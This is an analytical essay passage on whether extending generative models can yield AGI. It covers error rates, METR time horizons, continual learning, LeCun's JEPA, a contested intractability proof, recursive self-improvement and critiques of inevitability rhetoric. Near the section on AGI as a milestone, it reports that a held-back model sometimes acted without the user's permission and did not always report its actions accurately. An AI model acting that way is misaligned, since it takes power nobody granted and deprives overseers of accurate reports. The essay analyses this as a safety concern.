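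Larger models may not be enough by themselves, though. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, describes how accuracy falls rapidly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is simple. This happens in models of different sizes, and the paper argues that developers have to break long tasks into parts to make performance stable.

Models are also not always good at correcting their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right and then corrected 26.8% of its mistakes. The strongest model in the experiment got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its mistakes. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in which case self-correction could get worse as models improve. But a low correction rate matters less when there are few mistakes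 to correct. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 finished with about 75% right and the stronger model with about 95%.

### How long a task models can complete

METR's tests of whole tasks show the combined effect of an AI's mistakes and its recovery from them. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

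In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that it had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

If the model failed only because it made unrecoverable errors at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the model fails some tasks for reasons other than their length. Even with a constant error rate, the 99% horizon would be only about 14 minutes.

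Reliability is nevertheless improving. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 70 minutes. This is good evidence that developers can reduce errors on well-defined software tasks without abandoning generative models. It is weaker evidence about work where mistakes go unnoticed for weeks, because a system has little chance to correct an undetected error.

### Learning after training ends

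Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training ends. Current models don't learn this way because their parameters (weights) stay fixed while people use them.

Companies have practical reasons for keeping the parameters fixed. Many customers share one model, so an update based on one customer's documents could reveal them to another, and a malicious user could train it to behave badly. A model that kept changing would also no longer be the one the company had tested. Even careful updates can damage existing abilities, because training on new material alters parameters they depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

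External memory, such as notes that the harness saves for later, avoids some of these difficulties. It works well for information that is easy to write down and find again, such as a client's preference for invoices in euros. Memory features also made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But an agent that relies on notes may have a record of what happened yesterday without having become any better at the work.

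Developers could go further and regularly train a separate copy of the model on each customer's corrected work. This would use existing methods, but it would be expensive, and they would have to repeat it whenever a better base model came out. The number of corrections needed may be a more serious obstacle. A person might need only five to change a habit. If a model needed 500 and its manager made two each working day, the change would take about a year.

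Some people see continual learning mainly as a matter of cost, while others think it requires a new learning method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) treats efficient algorithms for updating a model's weights during use as something researchers or AI systems might still discover. The gap therefore remains open, and notes do not fully close it.

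### How much data a mind needs

Joscha Bach objects to how models learn, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. In his lecture, LeCun estimated that a language model's training text contained about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

LeCun also compared the two in bytes, with a very different result. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the 2 million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, which is about 50 times the language model's 2 × 10^13 bytes.

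Counting words supports Bach's objection that people learn far more efficiently than models, while counting bytes supports LeCun's objection that models lack the right kind of data. Neither count measures useful information. Much of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a second earlier, and children born blind still develop general intelligence. Both counts also leave out how evolution has shaped the brains people start with.

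Inefficient training matters less under definitions based on paid work, because developers can copy a model once it is trained, but ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn as efficiently as a human. Even under that definition, LeCun's example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours leaves out the 17 years spent learning about roads, objects and other people. The fairest comparison is how quickly a trained model and a person each learn something new, and the best models now learn ARC-AGI-3's games about as efficiently as people.

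### LeCun's alternative for the physical world

The Decoder reports a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about whether language models can keep improving. Brown compared next-word prediction with evolution, in which a simple rule produces complex results at a large enough scale. He cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems outside their training data, and saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun accepted that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form, but said they lack a basic understanding of physical reality.

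LeCun argues, in part, that predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model can give a probability to every token that might come next. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of the differences between them don't matter. A system can predict whether a car will stop at a junction without predicting how every leaf on a nearby tree will move.

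LeCun therefore proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of what happens next rather than every detail. One part of the system turns the input so far into a representation, and another does the same for what happens next. A third part learns to predict the second representation from the first. If the system gave every scene the same representation, its predictions would always be right but useless, so training also rewards representations that retain information about the scene.

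In LeCun's design, a system would plan by using such a world model to predict the results of different actions, then choosing the sequence that best met its goal without breaking fixed safety rules. It would also plan at several levels. To plan a trip from New York to Paris, it might first decide on going to the airport and catching a plane, then work out how to reach the airport, and then work out smaller steps such as getting out of a chair.

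The results in the lecture include DINOv2, an image model that learns by comparing representations. With a simple classifier added, it correctly identified 86.5% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It could also estimate how far away objects were. These results are good evidence that a system can learn useful visual features without reproducing every pixel, but they do not test the planning that LeCun considers essential.

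Several of LeCun's claims about language models have become less accurate. In 2024 he said they were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. By 2026 they used tools routinely and had produced proofs that software could verify. He also objected that models perform a fixed number of computational steps between input and output, but they can perform many more by reasoning for longer before they answer.

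His claims about physical skill have held up better. He pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table, and the models that Artificial Analysis tested on a simulated humanoid could not load a washing machine. Some of this gap may be easy to close, since better controls doubled Astra's success rate at standing bottles upright. But that task was simple, and nobody has shown that better controls would be enough for ordinary housework. The gap matters only for some definitions of AGI, because METR's definition and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical work.

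### Whether AGI through learning is mathematically impossible

A more radical objection is that extending the same models could never be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a human-like system by learning from data is intractable. They accept that it is possible in principle, but argue that the time and data required grow too fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle for anyone to do it in practice.

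Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer must find a program, no larger than a given size, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. The learning method does not have to succeed every time. These conditions are much easier than those real developers face, so they argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

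The proof relates this task to a problem that theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a small program can predict every label or no small program can do noticeably better than chance, and must work out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the labelled inputs and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect program existed, and repeated failure would show that none did. Since this would quickly solve an intractable problem, the fast learning method cannot exist.

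Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that makes enormous numbers of errors when properly tested. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because a practical way to build and combine the pieces would be a practical way to build the whole. If they were right, the fourth premise would be false no matter what developers added.

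Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a mistake in the proof. The engineer's task involves examples of human behaviour, but the intractable problem allows almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Some of these patterns come from cryptographic functions, which are extremely hard to reverse. A learning method could fail on them and still work on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of the game.

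Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions about other tasks. If labelled photographs replaced the examples of human behaviour, the proof would show that learning to classify the images in ImageNet is intractable, although computers already do it well. It would even rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones. Learning methods succeed at such tasks partly because they have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had biases that suited images.

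Defenders of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour is impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that encrypted messages are unpredictable only if the training data leave out the secret key, and that leaving it out makes the problem artificial. Learning might be much easier if the data included people's intermediate steps or computer code for the procedure.

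Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning can produce AGI, but his objection is convincing. The practical conclusion drawn from the theorem also fits poorly with how language models perform. By the scaling law for Chinchilla, a model of its size typically gives the next token in human writing a probability of about 14%, whereas a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Success at one level of complexity cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but for the same reason the theorem does not show that the level needed for AGI is out of reach.

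### Whether AI can close the gaps itself

If developers cannot close the remaining gaps, AI systems might help close them by doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

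These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster research is going. More code is not necessarily better code, and a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), objects that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. If he is right, AI may be speeding up programming without getting much better at the rest of research.

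Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even if neither human labour nor computing power grew. This requires better AI to make research more productive, and that research to produce better AI, without the effect shrinking each time.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate that making training methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both tripled each year, so multiplying effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. To keep the process going, 6.5 extra points must therefore make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

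The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

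Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the process further from the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining now but could become so soon.

Several bottlenecks could prevent this. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million, but further improvements to that process can save at most another $5 million. Progress would speed up for a while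 and then stall unless AI also improved the other process.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Even a strong feedback loop between the two could be slow, because developers have to train, evaluate and deploy a new system before it can help with research, and each advance may be harder to find than the last.

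The fourth premise depends mostly on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate progress on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code more efficient, than on broader abilities. AI systems might therefore become extremely good at mathematics and programming while continual learning and judgement improve slowly. Progress could still spread to these abilities if a system searching for ways to raise benchmark scores discovered a better way to learn.

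### When an extended model is still the same approach

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the AI researchers who responded thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. They answered before the release of GPT-5 and before almost all the results that now best support the stepping-stone argument. For example, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and Astra later scored 95%. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what researchers think now.

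Later progress does not prove the respondents wrong, however, because it did not come only from scaling. Developers also changed how they trained models, let them reason for longer and built better harnesses. It is unclear whether these changes count as part of the "current approaches" of early 2025, since the first reasoning models already existed then. The fourth premise has the same problem, because it depends on how much developers can change before they have built a different kind of model.

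| Change | Is it still the same approach? |
|---|---|
| A larger model with more training text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Probably, since the model still generates tokens |
| Notes, search engines and proof checkers | Yes for the whole system, but the model itself has not gained the ability |
| Parameters that keep changing during use | Unclear, since this could require a new learning method |
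| A JEPA-style planner that uses a language model only to talk to people | No, since most of the ability comes from the planner |

Supporters can make the stepping-stone argument impossible to refute by counting every successful addition as an extension of generative models. Critics can likewise count every successful fix as a major redesign, which would make it impossible to refute LeCun's claim that accumulating errors cannot be fixed without one.

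A fairer test would determine where a system's abilities come from. Testers could replace the generative model with a much weaker one, leave everything else in place and measure how much worse the system performed. If a language model uses a chess program to choose its moves, a weaker language model might play almost as well, which would show that the chess ability comes from the program. Replacing the model in a programming agent would probably do much more damage. The test would not always give a clear answer, because some components are useful only in combination.

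Supporters could also make a testable prediction, for example that the first system to score above 95% on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues will get most of its ability from a model trained by predicting tokens and by reinforcement learning. The prediction would be wrong if a system built around a JEPA reached that score first.

AI-run research could complicate the answer, because a language model might help invent a different kind of system that then replaced it. If that system were AGI, generative models would have led to it historically, but the fourth premise would still be false, because developers would have replaced those models instead of extending them.

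## Evolution as a description of AI progress

People who describe AI as developing in stages often say that it evolves, as Glenn did in his submission to the United Nations. "Evolve" can mean at least three different things.

"Evolution" can simply mean succession, with one product replacing another, as GPT-5 replaced GPT-4. Nobody disputes that this happens, but a succession doesn't support a prediction by itself. A list of French kings made in 1780 would also have shown a long succession, but it would not have helped anyone predict that France would become a republic twelve years later.

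"Evolution" can also mean development through necessary stages, as when a caterpillar becomes a pupa and then a butterfly. People can confidently predict what a caterpillar will become because they have watched many others. They cannot predict AGI in the same way, because AI has only one history and people disagree about whether anyone has seen its last stage. AI has also partly departed from the expected order, since it produced new mathematics before it could do routine office work reliably. This sense of "evolution" is old. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, includes progressive theories from the nineteenth century among the theories that scholars have called "cultural evolution".

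In biology, evolution by natural selection requires individuals that vary, an environment in which some reproduce more than others, and offspring that inherit their parents' traits. These conditions support the prediction that a population will become better suited to its environment, but they do not imply a final stage. Anyone who uses the biological meaning of "evolution" to argue that AGI comes next has switched to a different meaning, development through fixed stages, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

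### The ladder and the bush

The ladder of nature is an old ranking of living things on a single scale from lowest to highest, with humans at or near the top. It resembles the single scale of intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. Many people kept the ranking after accepting evolution, and imagined each kind of living thing evolving into the one above it.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career arguing against this picture. In an April 1976 column for Natural History, he wrote that human ancestry looks more like a bush than a line. Anthropologists had once arranged human ancestors in a sequence of three species, from the small-brained *Australopithecus africanus* through *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Fossils from East Africa then suggested that three kinds of early human relative had lived at the same time, none of them clearly descended from another.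 Because only one branch survives today, it is easy to mistake it for the main line of descent.

Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), applied the argument to life as a whole. He described natural selection as a principle of "local adaptation, not of general advance or progress". A parasite, for example, may do well by becoming simpler. Gould accepted that the most complex organisms today are far more complex than those of three billion years ago, but he attributed this to life's simple beginnings. The first cells were about as simple as a living thing can be, a limit he called the "left wall", so life could expand only towards greater complexity.

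For example, suppose 1,000 lineages start at complexity 1, the minimum. In each period, a lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down by one, except that a lineage at 1 stays there instead of moving down. After two periods, about 500 lineages are at 1, 250 are at 2 and 250 are at 3. The maximum has tripled and the average has risen to 1.75, although nothing favours complexity. The simplest lineages are still the most common, as bacteria are on Earth.

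Gould also thought that accidents had decided much of the history of life. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for 100 million years without displacing them, and might never have done so if an asteroid had not hit the Earth. He concluded that people can explain this history afterwards but could not have predicted it with any precision, and that humans would almost certainly not appear again if evolution started over. However, he allowed for local trends, such as snails evolving stronger shells when crabs evolve stronger claws.

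### AI's neglected branches

AI also has a branching history, which Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. In the early 1980s, industry turned to expert systems, which followed rules written by specialists. These often failed in new situations because the rules left out the common sense that the specialists relied on. Neural networks became prominent only around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

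Someone describing the stages of AI in 1985 would probably have put expert systems at the most advanced stage and expected the next advance to build on them. Today's language models instead descend from neural networks, a branch of research that was then out of favour. The staged picture of AI similarly extends the most successful current branch to AGI. That branch may well continue, but LeCun's JEPA or a less well-known approach could overtake it.

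Gould noticed that paintings of the history of life stop showing fish once land animals appear, although bony fish went on to make up more than half of all vertebrate species. Describing AI development in stages similarly implies that narrow AI ended when generative models arrived. But people still use chess programs and protein-folding systems, and a language model can use specialised programs as tools.

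### How selection works when people do the selecting

AI development resembles natural selection in some ways. Companies try many versions of a model, keep those that score well or sell, and base the next versions on them. Reinforcement learning works similarly on a smaller scale, by making high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

The differences are at least as important. Researchers choose changes they expect to help, whereas genetic mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. An AI company can also read about a rival's method and build its own version, but a whale cannot acquire a useful gene from a horse. OpEdNews quotes a 1987 passage in which Gould contrasts genetic change with human culture, where people pass on useful discoveries directly by writing and teaching. He wrote that five minutes with a wheel or a snowshoe might let an artisan from one culture adopt a major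 achievement of another.

Biologists call the direct inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Times Higher Education's *The industrial evolution* discusses whether such inheritance changes the mechanism of evolution or only makes the search for better designs more efficient. Either way, it makes technology improve much faster than organisms do. According to Kirkus Reviews, Gould wanted to replace the word "evolution" with "change" when discussing culture, and he accepted that inventions such as writing had allowed great leaps in technical progress. His argument against progress in biology is therefore not an argument against progress in AI, but it does show that anyone who predicts such progress needs reasons from outside biology.

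AI development also differs from evolution in that people choose its goals, benchmarks and funding, while a drought kills some animals and spares others without any purpose. If the comparison holds, models should improve most at whatever those people reward. The record fits this fairly well. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where software can score the results, and Opus 5 gained much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on the less famous puzzles of Witness. But an engineer could have made the same prediction without comparing AI to evolution.

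### Whether deliberate aim can supply a direction

Developers' goals can give AI progress some of the direction that biological evolution lacks. Natural selection cannot favour a trait for being useful a million years later, but a company can spend years on a method that is useless until it is finished. People can also try another method when one fails, while keeping the same goal. Engineers got people to the moon this way, which no process of blind variation was likely to do.

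However, having a goal does not make it achievable. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn other metals into gold. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, says everyone now acknowledges that the programme failed.

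An aim can guide development only if people can tell whether they are getting closer to it. AI companies do not share a definition of AGI, and they choose between models by benchmark scores, sales and other partial measures. A company that followed these measures could end up with an excellent programming agent that learned nothing from its work.

Earlier choices can also keep people using a poor design. The Los Angeles Times' *Natural Reflections on an Imperfect World* (1991) gives Gould's example of the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout kept the keys of early typewriters from jamming and stayed in use after that problem was gone. Chips and software built for today's models might similarly slow the adoption of a better kind of system.

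The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technology has a direction of its own. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, he accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off (an S-curve). But he argues that each new technology builds on earlier ones and starts a steeper curve, so overall progress remains exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the coming fusion of human and machine intelligence our "destiny".

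Extending a curve is weak support for such a law. The historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, wrote in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers S-curves, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. A trend is a better guide when there is a known reason for it to continue, but even then it may not show when a particular goal will be reached. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen fairly steadily, but no score on it is defined as AGI.

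### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is inferring from an early success that one is on a continuous path to the final goal. Mitchell attributes the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied it to the claim that AI researchers had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" ever since their first programs. On that view, any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this view to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

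Mitchell gives three examples of systems described this way. Admirers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, "a first step into cognitive systems". Commentators described GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell argues that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people often assume the field has moved that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle they overlook is common sense.

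The monkey in the tree is slightly closer to the moon, but calling this progress towards the moon is absurd because even the tallest tree would take it only about 100 metres up. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, which is lower than many monkeys climb. But it was a real step towards the moon, because the rockets that later went there worked on the same principle.

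An impressive result is therefore not enough to show that an advance is a step towards a distant goal. Better evidence would be:

- **A known remaining distance.** People can say what is left to do and measure how quickly they are doing it, as when builders have finished 30 miles of a 100-mile road.
- **A shared mechanism.** The method behind the early success can also produce the later ones, as with Goddard's rocket.
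- **Successful predictions.** People who think they are on the path say in advance what the next advances will be, and turn out to be right.

None of these is conclusive by itself. A path can lead to a problem that nobody knows how to solve, a mechanism can reach a limit, and a few correct predictions can be luck.

### Whether GPT-3 was a real step

GPT-3 works more like today's chatbots than Deep Blue does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and developers still begin by training chatbots this way. Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and nobody produced today's chatbots by extending it.

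Some predictions also came true, such as the one that Hoffmann and colleagues tested with Chinchilla, although scaling laws did not show which abilities would appear. In 2008, Shane Legg predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, a forecast that Mitchell listed among the optimistic ones in 2021. Legg's forecast now looks much better than Simon's, although whether it was right depends on how "human level" is defined. It is also weak evidence for any particular path, because with so many forecasts, at least one was likely to come close.

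GPT-3's successors can do some things that once seemed very hard. Mitchell named holding a conversation as one of the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of what they see and walking down a crowded pavement. Language models now converse fluently, and GPT-5 scored well for general knowledge, including common sense, in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. However, AI still does badly at many physical tasks.

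The remaining distance to AGI was unknown in 2020 and is still unknown. The 43 percentage points missing from GPT-5's total score of 57% are not equally difficult, so the score does not show how much of the work remained. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the improvement from one to the other gives no basis for estimating how long that gap will take to close.

In hindsight, grouping GPT-3 with Deep Blue and Watson was a mistake, because GPT-3 was a step towards much broader systems. People who consider those broader systems AGI can also call GPT-3 a step towards AGI. Under stricter definitions, whether it was one is still an open question. Development since GPT-3 could be progress towards AGI, or it could be large improvements to an approach that can't get there. The answer depends on whether developers can close gaps such as the lack of continual learning.

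GPT-3's fluent writing did not by itself show what would follow, so arguing from it alone is still the first-step fallacy. The conclusion of a fallacious argument can be true, however, and in 2020 the better reason for optimism was that performance had improved predictably with scale. Critics who today compare AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon need to explain why the current method will stop working, as Stuart Dreyfus could have explained why climbing trees would.

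### Whether this language makes AGI look inevitable

A different criticism concerns what talk of paths and stages does to public debate. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He argues that both make AGI seem historically inevitable, and finds four techniques in each:

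- The author distances himself from hype or acknowledges complications, then makes sweeping predictions.
- He presents the technology as the next step in a long history, which hides the choices that companies and investors made.
- He admits to risks, but they do little to limit his optimism.
- He makes companies like his own seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

Barkett argues that because two competitors with different cultures wrote in the same way, their shared position must explain part of the similarity. This is plausible, but two essays are weak evidence. He acknowledges that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed, that no other company is in a directly comparable position, and that his method cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

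The passages Barkett quotes support the charge of inevitability better for Altman than for Amodei. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which suggests a fixed series. He then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett takes the word "path" to imply that the destination already exists. However, people have to supply the compute, energy and will, so the sentence also implies that they could decide not to. Altman was blunter in a 2021 essay, where he called the coming future "unstoppable", according to Fisher and Severini.

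Amodei's most deterministic passage is about the direction of politics, not of AI. He writes that humanity was "already headed" towards the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, "at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI offers a chance to get there faster. He explicitly stops short of calling this outcome inevitable. His predictions about medicine describe what "powerful AI" could do, for example fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. They support the claim that AGI would matter, but not the claim that it will arrive.

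The AI Now Institute focuses on who benefits from what it calls the mythology around AGI. It argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment in chips and data centres, and gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing AI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", and cites as one example Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people will not coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, more data centres are worthwhile because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

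AI Now overstates some of what it criticises. It claims that companies constantly say AGI is "months or weeks away", but one of its two sources, the Microsoft paper on GPT-4, instead described the model as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Elsewhere, AI Now quotes a less extreme industry estimate of "as little as two years".

The main reply to these criticisms is that having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. A company that sells umbrellas benefits from a forecast of rain, but the forecast may still be right. The motive does make the company's claim less informative. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would say AGI is near if it is, and a 90% chance that it would say so if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near should raise this to only about 51% after hearing the company say so. Listeners then have to rely on other evidence,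 such as test results that outsiders can check.

Barkett largely accepts this reply. He says his point is that Altman's and Amodei's visions cannot replace a wider public debate, not that the two men are wrong. AI Now does challenge the technical claim, partly by citing a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 84% of respondents said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. The survey is the right kind of evidence, but it is now out of date.

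The belief that AGI is inevitable can also help make it inevitable. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that expect AGI feel pressure to build it first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their argument explains why so many organisations keep trying, but not whether they will succeed, because competition can bring in more money and researchers but cannot guarantee that a method will work. The race also doesn't have to continue, since people could still decide to spend the money on something else.

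## AGI as a research goal and a milestone

The claim that AGI's arrival would be an important event is separate from the claim that AGI is a good research goal. Gubrud thought its arrival would matter enormously because it might start wars, which is not a reason to pursue AGI sooner. Someone else might consider AGI a useful goal and still expect its arrival to pass almost unnoticed.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

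In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its o3 model, some commentators called it AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They argued that no threshold of ability marks a sharp change in what AI systems can do or how they affect the world, and that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company declared that it had built AGI. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was an exception at the time, but the companies have since dropped it.

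Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project. The first nuclear explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, nobody could be sure that AGI had arrived, partly because performance at paid work depends on what people allow an AI to do. For example, an AI cannot fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not allow.

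They also expect the economic effects to be slow. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable mainly because it lasted so long. For the same reason, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, which matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

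On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or how well it can do a given task, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system, for instance by letting it order materials or direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no level of capability at which humans must lose control.

The distinction between capability and power has become harder to maintain. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model sometimes carried out tasks without asking the user's permission and did not always report its actions accurately, according to the Infobae column. A model that behaves like this can gain power that nobody decided to give it. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back, however, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have strong incentives not to deploy AI without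 adequate oversight. The problem also had little to do with AGI. The column compares today's danger to an employee who is good at many things and holds keys he has not yet earned.

### Thresholds that could change what is possible

Gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. A car that needs human help once a day has to carry a driver, but one that never needs help can work as a taxi with nobody at the wheel. AI research might have a similar threshold. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do its share of the work 100 times as fast:

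| Share of the work that AI does | Length of project | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, while automating the last tenth raises it from 9 times to 100 times the original speed. If the faster research then produced better AI researchers, the gains could build on each other. This is a good reason to treat AI that can replace AI researchers as a milestone.

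Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks AI may not remove, such as limited computing power, the need to collect some data from people, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. If experiments that AI cannot speed up take 20 of the project's 100 days, automating everything else cuts the project to 20.8 days, a speedup of less than five times. But they accept that they could be wrong. They say self-improving AI might bring some sudden changes even if most of the economy adapts slowly, and they want early warning systems for such AI.

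This threshold differs from AGI under most definitions. An AI could replace AI researchers without being able to follow a film, and a system that met a loose definition of AGI might be no use for research. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, either milestone could come long before the other. Someone worried about runaway AI research should therefore measure AI's contribution to that research directly.

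### Six traps for researchers

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal for the whole field. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

One problem is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals and wrongly assume that they agree. Huang and Hassabis seem to have done this when they gave very different dates for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested ideas in themselves. They cite an argument that open disagreement about privacy, another contested idea, has helped it adapt to new technology.

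They call another trap "supercharging bad science". When a claim has no precise meaning, no experiment can show that it is false. One paper, for example, cited a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this was the same ability people have. Researchers also often explore data without a clear hypothesis and then present the results as if they had set out to test one.

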